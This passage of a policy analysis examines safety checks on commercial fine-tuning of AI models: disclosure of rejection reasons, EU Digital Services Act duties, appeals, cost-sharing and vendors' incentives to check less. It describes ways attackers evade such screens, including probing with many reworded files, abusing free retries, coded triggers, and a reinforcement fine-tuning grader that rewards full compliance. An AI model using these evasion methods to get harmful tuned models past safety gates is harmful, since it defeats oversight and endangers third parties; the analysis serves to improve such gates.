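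Guessing the cause of a rejection is slower after a failed model evaluation because every attempt requires another training run, which took about 45 minutes in the logs from failed OpenAI jobs. The training file may contain no harmful lines, and the customer hasn't seen the prompts that the model answered badly.

### The case for secrecy

Providers have a good reason not to explain rejections in full. If a provider gave a verdict on every line of a file, an attacker could write the same harmful example in 1,000 ways, upload them together, and keep the versions that the screen missed. A single yes-or-no verdict on the whole file would give the attacker one piece of information per job instead of 1,000.

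The mismatch between the public tool and the data screen is useful for the same reason. If OpenAI used the same classifier for both, an attacker could test and revise training data for free until every line passed. OpenAI could still warn customers that a clean result from the tool doesn't predict the result of the data screen, but its support team instead recommended the tool for predicting that result.

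Helping even a few attackers could do a lot of harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, the gate correctly rejects 45 harmful ones and wrongly rejects 199 harmless ones. Better explanations might let 100 of the honest customers fix their files. If a missed harmful model is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, one additional successful attacker would cancel that whole benefit.

An attacker who uses the explanation to pass the screen is a reason not to explain rejections only if they would have failed without it. Researchers have already gotten past these screens with coded text and secret triggers, without knowing the scores or thresholds. Some of the 45 harmful models would be accidents, and their owners would use the explanation to repair them. Vague messages also weaken security, because they lead honest customers to submit dozens of slightly different files, which looks a lot like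 an attacker probing the screen.

It makes more sense to ask what each piece of information is worth to each side than to treat disclosure as all or nothing.

| Information | Value to an honest customer | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Failed category | Narrows the search | Small, and both providers already give it for tuned models |
| Whether the result was just over the limit or far over | Shows whether a small change might be enough | Moderate, but each reading costs a job |
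| Up to ten flagged line numbers per category | Shows what kind of line to fix | Moderate |
| Every flagged line, with its score | Shows exactly what to fix | High, because one job tests many wordings |
| Test prompts and failed answers | Shows exactly how the model failed | High, because the attacker can train the model to refuse those prompts |
| Human review, with only the result disclosed | Can correct a mistake without any change to the data | Very small |

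A provider should be able to disclose the first three in most cases. If a customer resubmits a nearly identical file, the provider would need to show the same ten lines again. Otherwise, an attacker could collect the full list over several jobs. Customers with verified access could reasonably get more detail, since the provider knows who they are.

Human review is the safest option because the reviewer can see everything while the customer sees none of it. But Microsoft keeps only the verdict, so a reviewer there would probably have to rerun the evaluation and judge a new set of answers.

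### How customers get a review now

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide explains how to retrain a rejected model but doesn't mention an appeal. Customers instead write to support or post on the forum. After the academic researcher replied to the first support message, OpenAI encouraged the researcher to try again, but that attempt also failed. The researcher then emailed to ask for the dataset to be exempted and almost three weeks later had received no acknowledgment. A later poster in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* reported a month without a reply from either OpenAI's researcher access team or its safety specialists. Another customer thought bots were writing the support replies.

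The forum sometimes works better. An OpenAI representative looked up one customer's rejected image file and helped find the faces in it. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the customer learned that OpenAI had released a fix and that new jobs should work, but not what had gone wrong.

Staff on these forums don't always know the answer either. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (2025), a customer asked whether Azure had changed its CAPTCHA threshold. A moderator working for Microsoft replied that OpenAI had "likely" updated its policies and suggested checking the documentation.

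Slow replies matter more now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI stops accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027, so a customer who complains on 10 December 2026 and waits a month for an answer will get it too late to submit another job.

### What platforms must explain under European law

Social networks have been dealing with disputed automated decisions for much longer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives their users in the EU a right to reasons and a way to complain. Article 17, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, covers all hosting services, meaning services that store information at a user's request. When a host removes content or suspends service because that information is illegal or breaks its terms, it must explain:

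- what it has restricted, and for how long where relevant
- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- whether it used automated means
- which law or contract term it applied, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can contest the decision

The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". This probably allows withholding details that would help attackers. The article has an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, roughly spam, but no general exception for users who might exploit the explanation. EU lawmakers evidently thought most users should get an explanation even though some would misuse it.

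Online platforms, which are hosts that spread their users' content to the public, must also let users complain for at least six months after a decision. If the platform used automated tools, a person must be involved in the review. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding, or to court.

These complaints often succeed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints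 they resolved in the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million. The platforms reported those figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of them.

A release gate could have a very different reversal rate. The 30% covers only decisions that users appealed, usually because they thought they had a case, and a social media post is much easier to judge than a tuned model. The figures do show that large companies with years of practice often reverse their decisions on review. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law. Judging by the messages, most fine-tuning rejections also enforce the provider's own terms.

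### Whether these duties reach a fine-tuning service

The law applies to services offered to people and companies in the EU, wherever the provider is based, so a business customer can count as a user. It is harder to say whether fine-tuning counts as hosting. Article 3 defines hosting as storing information provided by, and at the request of, a user. The lawmakers gave cloud computing as an example but wanted each service judged by its technical functions.

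In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own instructions and files. Their argument is stronger for custom GPTs than for prompts, because users deliberately upload material and expect it to stay there. Training files are similar, since the customer writes or collects the examples, uploads them, and refers to the stored file when starting a fine-tuning job.

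Hacker and colleagues objected in 2023 that a generative model can't be a host because the model, not the user, produces the text. This objection is weak for a training file, which comes from the customer, and much stronger for the tuned model's answers. A provider could also argue that storage is incidental and that the customer is paying for training. The law can apply to one part of a service and not another, so a court might treat the file storage as hosting and the training as something else.

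Even if the provider is a host, Article 17 requires it to give reasons only for certain restrictions. The duty could plausibly apply when the provider refuses to train on a stored file because the file breaks its usage policies. That could count as suspending part of the service, although the provider might argue that it never started that part. The duty may well not apply when a model fails its evaluation, because the provider is then reacting to the model's answers and not directly to information the customer provided.

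The complaint rules almost certainly don't apply to either. A private tuned model doesn't spread the customer's training data to the public, and the European Parliament and Council said that cloud services shouldn't count as doing so when they act as infrastructure for someone else's website or app.

The Commission's decision on ChatGPT doesn't change this. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Fine-tuning has even less to do with search than the chat function does.

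If Article 17 covers the data screen, the current rejection messages are probably inadequate. OpenAI's standard message refers to its usage policies without identifying the rule or explaining how the file broke it. Microsoft's names a harm category. Neither explains how to contest the decision.

### A model notice and review procedure

Providers could adopt most of Article 17's requirements voluntarily. A notice for a rejected training file might read:

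> We did not train a model on your file support_notes.jsonl. Version 14 of our automated check, which took effect on 3 March, flagged some lines as instructions for self-harm, which section 2 of our usage policy forbids. The number of flagged lines was slightly above our limit. Examples are lines 18, 77, 203, 340 and 871. You can change lines like these and resubmit the file. If you think we made a mistake, you can ask for a review within 30 days without changing anything. We ask that you tell us what the model is for. A person will read the flagged lines and reply within five working days.

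For a rejected model, the provider would replace the line numbers with a short description of the requests the model answered badly, such as "questions about methods of self-harm, asked by someone claiming to be a nurse". The description shouldn't quote the test prompts.

The following time limits are proposals, not an industry standard.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The provider sends the notice | Immediately after the rejection |
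| The provider retests a model that was just over the limit | Same day |
| The customer asks for a review | 30 days |
| A reviewer decides and gives reasons | 5 working days |
| A second reviewer decides, if the customer disputes the result | 10 working days |
| The provider deletes the stored test answers | After 30 days, or when the review ends |

The retest would catch many chance failures before anyone has to complain. The provider could run 500 new prompts in the failed category only, which would cost about $2 on GPT-4.1 mini under the earlier budget. With a 5% limit, this test almost always passes a model with a true failure rate of 3% and almost never passes one with 8%, so a single retest would rarely let through a model well over the limit.

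A 30-day window is much shorter than the six months that platforms must allow. The provider has to keep the test answers for as long as customers can ask for a review, but Microsoft's customers may value its promise to keep only the verdict. Customers could choose between having the test answers stored and accepting that any review will require a new test.

The provider should record what share of rejections customers appeal, what share of appeals succeed, and how many days each decision takes, separately for the data screen and the model evaluation. It should also review a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed. If customers appeal 60 of the 244 rejections in the earlier example and win 45 of those appeals, the provider has reversed 18% of its rejections. But if it then reviews a random 40 of the other 184 and finds 30 mistakes, it can estimate that about 75% of all its rejections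 were wrong.

At the earlier estimate of $50 each, those 100 reviews would cost about $5,000, or 50 cents for each of the 10,000 jobs. The provider should also monitor the models it releases after a review, because a high reversal rate could also come from a reviewer who approves everything.

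## Deciding who pays for a strict threshold

A review can reverse a false rejection, but by then the customer has lost time and the provider has paid for computing. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini to turn staff requests into code for its in-house software. The training bill is $500 and the model is harmless, but the gate rejects it. The company edits its training file, fails a second time, and passes on the third attempt, two weeks late. The ledger below also includes a 10% chance that a company in this position gives up.

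| Loss | Amount | Calculation | Who bears it if the provider waives the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the two rejected models | $1,000 | 2 × $500 | Provider, and other customers through prices |
| Testing them | $64 | 2 × $32, for three checkpoints each | Provider, and other customers through prices |
| Staff time on data and repeat runs | $1,200 | 20 hours at $60 | Rejected customer |
| Delayed launch | $3,000 | 2 weeks at $1,500 | Rejected customer |
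| Product abandoned | $2,000 | 10% chance of losing $20,000 | Rejected customer, and sometimes the public |
| Provider's lost sales | $200 | 10% chance of losing $2,000 in profit | Provider |

The computing prices come from the earlier budget, and the other amounts are assumptions. The third training run isn't a loss, because the company would have paid for one successful run anyway.

The rejected customer bears $6,200 of the $7,464 total, or 83%. If the provider charged for the two rejected runs, the customer would lose $7,200, so waiving those charges saves the customer only 14%. For a customer with a 50-example file, the waiver saves 23 cents per run.

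Other customers may pay part of the provider's share. In the earlier example, the gate rejected 244 of 10,000 jobs. If each cost $532 in unbilled training and testing, the provider could recover the money by adding about $13 to the bill of each of the 9,756 customers whose models passed. That charge would cover the 45 harmful models as well as the 199 harmless ones rejected by mistake.

The public loses when an abandoned project would have helped people other than the customer. If the political research in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* were never published, the people who would have read it would bear some of the loss.

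### What providers charge for a rejected job

Microsoft promised in the 2025 version of its safety-evaluation page that Azure customers won't pay for training if either check fails. They also avoid the hourly hosting charge and the usage charge, because Azure won't deploy the model.

OpenAI's rule is harder to establish. The most detailed account is its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the answers the model writes during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to train o4-mini this way, and nothing for safety checks on the dataset or for the safety evaluation afterward. In the guide's example, a job takes six hours, including 20 minutes of dataset safety checks and 30 minutes of safety evaluations. The customer pays $400 for the four hours of training. Charging the same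 hourly rate for the safety checks and evaluations would have added $83, or 21%, to the bill.

The guide doesn't specify who pays for training if the finished model then fails its evaluation. OpenAI bills the customer when training completes, which happens before the evaluation fails, so a $400 charge would fit the rule. But OpenAI also promises that customers pay only for work they keep in their model or intentionally abandon, and a customer with a blocked model could argue that they have done neither. The question no longer matters for tuned o4-mini, the only model priced in the guide, because OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026.

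OpenAI explains how it checks models made by supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, but not whether it charges for a model it blocks. Its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, don't cover this either. The May 2025 version of its services agreement makes fees non-refundable unless the law requires a refund or the agreement specifically permits one, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same clause in a copy from August 2026. The clause doesn't establish that OpenAI charges for blocked models.

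Customers can check an OpenAI invoice against the number of billable tokens in each job's record. The services agreement gives them 30 days from the invoice date to dispute it.

Providers may bill cancelled jobs differently from rejected ones. Together AI charges customers for the training steps completed before they cancel, according to its *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs*. OpenAI's reinforcement guide has a similar rule. If a provider charges for cancelled jobs but not for rejected ones, a customer who notices a bad example halfway through can save money by letting the job finish and fail. The provider then pays for the rest of the training and for the test.

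### The customer with a $500 rejection

The best public evidence of how OpenAI handles supervised fine-tuning jobs is a customer's complaint from May 2026, titled *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* The customer described tuning a model on a deterministic domain-specific language (DSL). OpenAI's check rejected the job for "harassment", although the customer said the training data didn't contain a single negative word.

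The customer had spent about $35,000 with OpenAI in the past year. Earlier jobs had also failed because of what the customer considered false flags, but they cost only $5 each, and the customer hadn't thought them worth a complaint. This time the customer wanted a refund, a free run, or an exemption for the model.

The customer later reported that OpenAI's support AI said the $500 was never deducted, because the job had failed. If so, OpenAI treats at least some rejected supervised jobs the way Microsoft does, and the customer may not have paid for the $5 failures either. But this is one person's summary of an automated answer, and the terms discussed above don't confirm it.

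Even without a charge, the customer had no model. They had been trying for a week to run another job, but it was stuck at file validation. At $60 an hour, eight and a half hours of staff time would cost more than the disputed bill.

A customer in this position would struggle to recover the other losses. OpenAI's services agreement excludes lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap here would be about $35,000, but most of the loss from a delayed launch would be excluded as lost profit. OpenAI promises that its services will work broadly as documented, but the documentation includes the safety checks, so it is hard to argue that a rejection breaks that promise.

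Customers who pay in advance may not get cash back even when OpenAI waives a charge. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, prepaid credit is non-refundable unless the law requires a refund, and normally expires after a year. A customer who bought $500 of credit for a job that OpenAI rejected would keep the credit but have to find another use for it.

### When the provider bears only part of each loss

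The earlier decision rule, to reject a model whose probability p of being harmful is above L/(L + H), counts everyone's losses from a false rejection (L) and a missed harmful model (H). If a provider bears only a share a of the first loss and a share b of the second, and considers only its own interests, it will reject when

pbH > (1 − p)aL

or

p > aL / (aL + bH)

If a and b are equal, they cancel out, and the provider sets the same threshold as before. If a is smaller than b, the gate will be too strict, and if a is larger, it will be too lenient.

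The provider in the ledger bears $1,264 of the $7,464 loss, so a is 17%. The table below uses that share and assumes H is 100 times L. It also uses the earlier simplified test, in which 50 of 10,000 models are harmful and each model gets 100 prompts. Harmless models fail 3% of the prompts and harmful ones fail 8%.

| Whose losses count | Rejects if the chance of harm is above | Failures allowed | Harmless models rejected | Harmful models released |
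|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1% | 5 | 804 | 9 |
| Provider's, with a = 17% and b = 50% | 0.3% | 4 | 1,812 | 4.5 |
| Provider's, with a = 17% and b = 1% | 15% | 8 | 32 | 30 |

In the second row, the provider expects to bear half of any harm, perhaps because a scandal would drive away its customers. It therefore allows one fewer failure than it should. This stops four or five more harmful models, saving 448L, but rejects about 1,000 more harmless ones, costing 1,008L. The provider gets 224L of that benefit and pays only 171L of the cost, so it profits from the stricter gate even though everyone together is worse off.

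The provider in the last row bears almost none of the harm. That could happen if criminals used a tuned model for fraud and nobody traced the messages back to it. By allowing eight failures, the provider avoids 772 false rejections but releases about 21 more harmful models, at a cost of 2,064L. It pays only 21L of that and saves 131L.

One provider could make both mistakes, because b depends on the kind of harm. A model that produced sexual content involving minors could badly damage the provider's reputation, whereas a fraud might never reach the news, so the provider would be too strict about the first and too lenient about the second. Its share of the loss from a false rejection also varies between customers. It would lose more future profit by upsetting a customer who spends $35,000 a year than one who spends $5, so it has a reason to review the large customer's rejection first.

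OpenAI's contract reduces both shares. It lowers a by excluding lost profits, and it lowers b by requiring customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over their application or content. The usual cap doesn't apply to this duty. But the contract can't prevent bad publicity, and a bankrupt customer can't pay. The contract therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's gate is too strict or too lenient.

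Even if a and b are equal, the provider may spend too little on testing. Suppose a better grader would prevent 100 false rejections in 10,000 jobs and cost an extra $20 per job. It would save $746,400 and cost $200,000, so it would be worth buying. But the provider would get only $126,400 of the saving, so it would lose money on the grader unless it could raise its prices.

### Who benefits from a strict gate

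A rejection can save a careful customer from unknowingly serving a harmful model. *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model* describes a customer who ran every prompt in the training data through OpenAI's moderation tool before tuning. The customer also checked what users typed, but the model still produced discriminatory or violent language about 1–2% of the time. The customer suspected that the tool had missed abusive material in the training data.

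The customer was also checking the model's answers, so users probably didn't see most of the abusive ones. If the 1–2% counts only the answers that the tool flagged, the true rate could be higher. At 10,000 answers a day, even 1–2% means the filter has to stop 100 to 200 abusive answers daily.

The customer worried that these answers were putting the account at risk. Someone on the forum replied that checking both inputs and outputs was enough to comply with the agreement, and suggested stricter cutoffs. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI's later services agreement lets it suspend customers who violate its policies. A suspension could affect every product that uses the account, so a correct rejection before launch would do much less harm.

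But the gate would have to be very strict to help this customer. If the model had a 2% failure rate on test prompts, a gate that allowed up to five failures in 100 prompts would release it more than 98% of the time. Allowing only one failure would stop it about 60% of the time, but would also reject 26% of models with a 1% failure rate. A real gate might do better, because its prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers and ordinary users' prompts mostly aren't.

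People who use the customer's product also benefit from the check without paying for it. So do outsiders whom someone might otherwise have used a harmful model to defraud or harass. Customers who already test their own models thoroughly benefit much less. They still have to wait for the check and risk having a safe model rejected, and the prices they pay help cover the cost of checking everyone else's models.

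### Ways to divide the bill

Charges that barely matter to a large customer can be prohibitive for someone trying out 50 examples. The fees and deposit below are hypothetical.

| Charge | Customer with a $0.23 training bill | Customer with a $500 training bill |
|---|---|---|
| Free retry | Nothing | Nothing |
| $32 per evaluation | About 140 times the training bill | 6% |
| $100 deposit | About 440 times | 20% |
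| $50 for a human review | About 220 times | 10% |

Azure's waiver already amounts to free retries, since customers pay only for runs that pass. This helps small customers and gives the provider a financial reason to avoid rejecting harmless models after training. The provider has much less reason to avoid false rejections by the data screen, because rejecting a file early costs a few dollars at most, compared with $532 for rejecting a model after training and testing it. A provider could therefore save money by making the data screen too strict.

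Free retries also help attackers. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025) describes an Azure training option that is half price in exchange for using spare capacity that Microsoft can reclaim. A customer can run up to ten of these jobs at once. If each version of a harmful model has an 18% chance of passing, as the 8% model did in the earlier 100-prompt test, there is an 86% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The attacker would pay half price for the versions that pass and nothing for the others. A limit of two or three free retries for nearly identical files would still help most honest customers, particularly if the provider combined the test results.

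A fee per evaluation would make customers more careful about what they submit. They might clean their data first or ask the provider to test only one checkpoint. But the provider would then earn money every time it required a retest, so it should at least refund the fee for retests caused by its own mistakes.

Customers may also resent paying for a check they never requested. In September 2025, an Azure customer called noirot was surprised by a €10 charge labeled "Safety Evaluation Input Token", which was 20 times the cost of using the model, and asked how to turn the evaluation off. The charge wasn't for a release gate, which customers wouldn't be able to turn off. A provider could avoid this reaction by recovering the cost through hosting and usage charges after the model passes. That would suit small customers better, though the provider would lose money on models that nobody used.

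Deposits would discourage careless submissions, and customers whose models passed would lose only the temporary use of their money. But if the provider kept a $100 deposit after every rejection in the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, it would collect $24,400, including $19,900 from customers with harmless models. It should therefore keep a deposit only after a human reviewer confirms that the model was harmful, and preferably not when the harm was accidental. Even then, $100 wouldn't deter a serious criminal, and a much larger deposit would exclude students and small companies.

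Charging for human review would reduce the number of weak appeals. Suppose a customer has a 75% chance of winning and the review costs $50. If the provider keeps the fee regardless of the result, the customer should appeal only if the model is worth more than $67. If the provider refunds the fee when the customer wins, the customer should appeal if the model is worth more than $17. With a refund, the provider also pays for reviewing its own mistakes. For customers who can't risk $50, one free review a year would be a reasonable exception.

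Insurance could cover the losses that a waived fee doesn't. At a 2% false-rejection rate, insuring the $6,200 loss in the ledger would cost at least $124 per job, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurers would find this hard to price because providers don't publish their error rates. Customers with the riskiest data would be the most eager to buy a policy, and once insured, they would have less reason to fix that data. A small customer with a possible loss of $600 would pay a premium of only $12 on the same basis, which probably wouldn't cover the insurer's paperwork.

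The provider could offer a simpler form of insurance by paying a fixed $200 to every customer whose rejection it reverses. If it reversed all 199 false rejections in the earlier example, it would pay $39,800, or about $4 for each model that passed. The payment would help someone with a small project a lot but would do little for a company with a delayed product. The provider would have to watch for people who submitted harmless but suspicious-looking files to collect the $200. It would also have a new reason to deny appeals, which an outside reviewer would help counter.

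Making the provider liable for harm would raise b, which would help if the gate is too lenient. In the table's lenient case, the provider wouldn't need to pay for all the harm, because raising b from 1% to 17% would make it equal to a and bring the threshold back to 1%. In the strict case, more liability would make the problem worse, and the provider should instead pay more of the cost of false rejections.

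Current contracts mostly push liability onto customers. Thinking Machines, a fine-tuning company, uses its *SERVICE TERMS OF USE* to disclaim all responsibility to customers for the creation of their tuned models. OpenAI protects its API customers against certain intellectual-property claims over the model's output, but its service terms don't extend that protection to claims that the output caused some other harm.

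Making customers liable encourages them to test their own models, and they usually know more than the provider about who will use those models. But a small company can't pay a $700,000 claim, so its promise to cover the provider's losses is nearly worthless. The provider could require customers to carry liability insurance, which would be a routine expense for a bank but could stop a two-person start-up from fine-tuning.

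## When competing vendors check less

A start-up that has had three models rejected can take its training data to another vendor. If enough customers do this, the vendor with the strictest checks loses business to the one with the loosest, and every vendor has a reason to check less.

### What vendors document

OpenAI and Microsoft describe similar gates. Microsoft sells fine-tuning through Foundry, the current name for its AI platform on Azure.

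| | OpenAI | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Data screen | Yes | Yes, in four harm categories |
| Model evaluation | Yes, in 13 categories | Yes, in four categories |
| Customer vetting | A "trust tier" for training on images of people | Invitation only for GPT-5 |
| Access to the weights | None; a tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model | Customers deploy the model on Azure |

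Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune open-weight models (those whose developers have published the weights), such as Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 3B. The 2025 version of Microsoft's safety-evaluation page documents no check for any of these. A customer whose GPT-4o model fails could therefore fine-tune Qwen3 32B on the same platform instead and might not face a safety check.

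Microsoft already sells some riskier models with a warning. In its May 2026 Foundry update, Microsoft (2026) told customers that xAI's Grok 4.3 had a higher safety and jailbreak risk than some other models Microsoft sells directly. It advised them to read the model's documentation and run their own tests before using it. This advice was about the model before any fine-tuning.

Much less is clear about the other vendors. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company Tessl, says that Google offers tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI and Amazon offers tuning of Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. It doesn't describe either company's checks. Microsoft's update mentions that Fireworks runs open-weight models on Foundry, and Ministral 3B comes from Mistral, but neither fact shows what those two companies check when a customer tunes a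 model with them directly. Together AI's refund rules and the terms of Thinking Machines, which runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, cover money and liability. It would be unfair to rank any of these six vendors below OpenAI or Microsoft on this evidence.

A buyer comparing vendors should ask whether customers can download the tuned weights. Once a customer downloads them, the vendor can't filter that copy's answers, watch for misuse or shut it down, so the safety check before release is the vendor's last control over it.

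### The argument for a race to the bottom

In a hypothetical market, two vendors each earn $1,000,000 a year from fine-tuning when both keep a strict gate. A vendor that relaxes its gate saves $50,000 in testing and reviews. If its rival stays strict, it also wins over $300,000 worth of the rival's customers. Attackers go to whichever vendor checks less and do $800,000 of extra harm in total, whether one vendor relaxes or both do. Each vendor bears a quarter of the harm done with its models.

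| Vendor A | Vendor B | A's profit | B's profit | Harm borne by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Relaxed | Strict | $1,150,000 | $700,000 | $600,000 |
| Strict | Relaxed | $700,000 | $1,150,000 | $600,000 |
| Relaxed | Relaxed | $950,000 | $950,000 | $600,000 |

A earns more by relaxing its checks whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax, and each ends up $50,000 worse off than if both had stayed strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the damage falls on third parties, who lose $600,000.

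The harm is the same whether one vendor relaxes its checks or both do, because attackers need only one lax vendor. A vendor that stays strict alone does little to stop them, but it can still catch accidents among its own customers, which the table leaves out.

Whether a vendor profits from relaxing its checks depends on b, the share of the harm that it bears. Against a strict rival, relaxing gains the vendor $350,000 and costs it b × $800,000, so relaxing is profitable if b is below 44%. Against a relaxed rival, the vendor takes on only half of the harmful customers, which halves the cost, so relaxing is profitable if b is below 87.5%.

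| Vendor's share of the harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | Both relax, and both earn more than if both had stayed strict |
| 12.5% to 44% | Both relax, and both earn less |
| 44% to 87.5% | Neither relaxes first, but if both have relaxed, neither tightens alone |
| Above 87.5% | Both stay strict |

Vendors in the second row should welcome a common standard because it would protect them from each other, while vendors in the first row should oppose one, even though outsiders lose the most there. In the third row, the timing of liability matters a lot, because liability that would have kept two strict vendors strict isn't enough to make them strict again once both have relaxed their checks.

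### When the argument fails

In the first table, a vendor gains $150,000 by checking less than a strict rival. It would lose money overall if this drove away customers worth more than that. When Microsoft introduced a check in 2024, one reason it gave was that customers worried about losing safeguards, so some buyers evidently care. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* argues that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that tuning has made their model less safe. They are unlikely to pay extra to test for this.

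Even careful buyers have trouble rewarding the stricter vendor, because they can't tell which one it is. Two companies can both advertise a "safety evaluation" even if one catches 90% of harmful models and the other 20%. As long as vendors don't publish error rates, customers will notice the rejections and delays much more easily than the protection.

Reputation could keep a vendor strict. If relaxing its checks brought more than a 15% chance of losing a year's profit in a scandal, the expected loss would exceed the $150,000 gain. This deterrent works best when journalists or investigators can trace harm to a particular vendor, and they may never trace a fraudulent email to one.

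Switching costs protect strict vendors too. A customer who leaves OpenAI can't take the tuned model, and has to tune a different one, adjust the prompts and test everything again. With the 2% false-rejection rate and the $6,200 loss used earlier, a customer expects to lose $124 per job to false rejections. If moving costs $5,000, the customer would have to avoid those losses on about 40 jobs to recover the money. A company that tunes one model a year would stay, unless a rejection had already stopped its launch.

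Liability raises b. A shared minimum standard would take away vendors' choice to relax their checks, whatever the value of b, if someone enforced it.

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business, though a vendor under pressure from less careful rivals might be expected to loosen its safety checks instead. It barred new organizations from fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will stop its remaining customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027.

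OpenAI gives no reason in its timetable, but Sawers quotes one from an email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't mention safety checks or their cost in the quoted passage.

OpenAI's recommended replacements fit this explanation. OpenAI suggests GPT-5.5 without tuning for customers who lose a tuned GPT-4, and GPT-5.4 mini for those who lose a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

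OpenAI may itself have caused some of the fall in demand. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer pointed out that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. Both date from April 2025. By the time OpenAI announced the closure, customers were choosing between tuning a model more than a year old and prompting a new one, so many would have chosen the new one even if tuning was still useful.

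Someone in the same thread suspected that a shortage of computing power led to the closure. A customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and thought the closure hurt the main appeal of its services. Neither claimed to have inside information.

Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant who thinks fine-tuning is dying because it is "too expensive, risky and time consuming" for vendors and users. Safety testing could be part of that expense, but Abdullin doesn't mention it, and no source connects safety testing to OpenAI's decision.

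According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts and tools around an untuned model. If Voss is right, the customers giving up tuning are mostly small ones, for whom a fixed-size safety test is most expensive relative to the job. The remaining customers would be easier to charge for a thorough check, but also better able to train a model without any vendor's permission.

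Companies that stay with OpenAI will still need to test their products. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Evals, its platform where customers could build tests and run them on their models. It pointed customers to Promptfoo, another testing tool.

### GPT-5 tuning by invitation

Microsoft has restricted access to the most capable OpenAI model it offers for tuning. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists two models, o4-mini and GPT-5. Both are generally available, but GPT-5 is "available by invitation only", and customers who want it must contact their Microsoft account team. In its May 2026 update, Microsoft announced the move from preview to this restricted release and promised stronger compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement. It didn't explain why it limited access.

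Microsoft may be turning customers away because it is short of computing power or support staff, or because it wants to avoid misuse. The restriction is therefore poor evidence about its safety policy, though it does mean Microsoft is currently willing to forgo some customers for this product.

Vetting customers makes particular sense for reinforcement fine-tuning, because the training data contains less for a screen to inspect. On Azure, each training example must end with the user's message, so the file needn't contain any of the answers the model will learn to give. The customer's grader, which is separate from the one used at the release gate, determines which answers the training rewards.

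An attacker could therefore upload requests with no harmful answers and a grader that gives the highest score for full compliance. A provider that inspected only the training file might miss the attack. Inspecting the grader too would help, and Microsoft can read the graders that Azure customers write as prompts or short Python programs. But Microsoft is also trying out graders that run on the customer's own server. A provider can't read that code and sees only the scores, so the provider would need to trust the customer or rely on testing the finished model.

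Azure also runs automatic evaluations during these jobs, but they measure progress on the customer's task. A rising score would mean the model is getting better at that task, whether the customer is honest or an attacker.

### Do rejected customers leave?

A race to the bottom requires customers to switch vendors when their jobs are rejected, and there is very little evidence that they do. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer called OpenAI's safety blocks "awful" after the same dataset was blocked a month later. Another listed blocked jobs on both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, which suggests they responded to a rejection by trying another OpenAI model. The customer with the disputed $500 bill also kept trying to run a new job at OpenAI.

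OpenAI's forum is a bad place to look for customers who have left, because someone who has moved to Google has little reason to come back and post about it. The discussion of the closure might have attracted a few former customers, but the customers who posted there complained about prices, wasted training and the small choice of models.

The closure makes this harder to study, because every OpenAI customer who still needs a tuned model will eventually have to move. In 2027, a list of former OpenAI customers at another vendor would include both people who left over rejections and people who left because of the closure.

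A vendor could measure whether rejections drive customers away by comparing customers whose models narrowly passed with those whose models narrowly failed. The two groups should be similar apart from the verdict, since chance decides many of the close cases. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second left within six months, the vendor would need about 200 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The illustrative provider with 244 rejections in 10,000 jobs would need several times that many jobs to find enough narrow failures, because most rejections aren't close.

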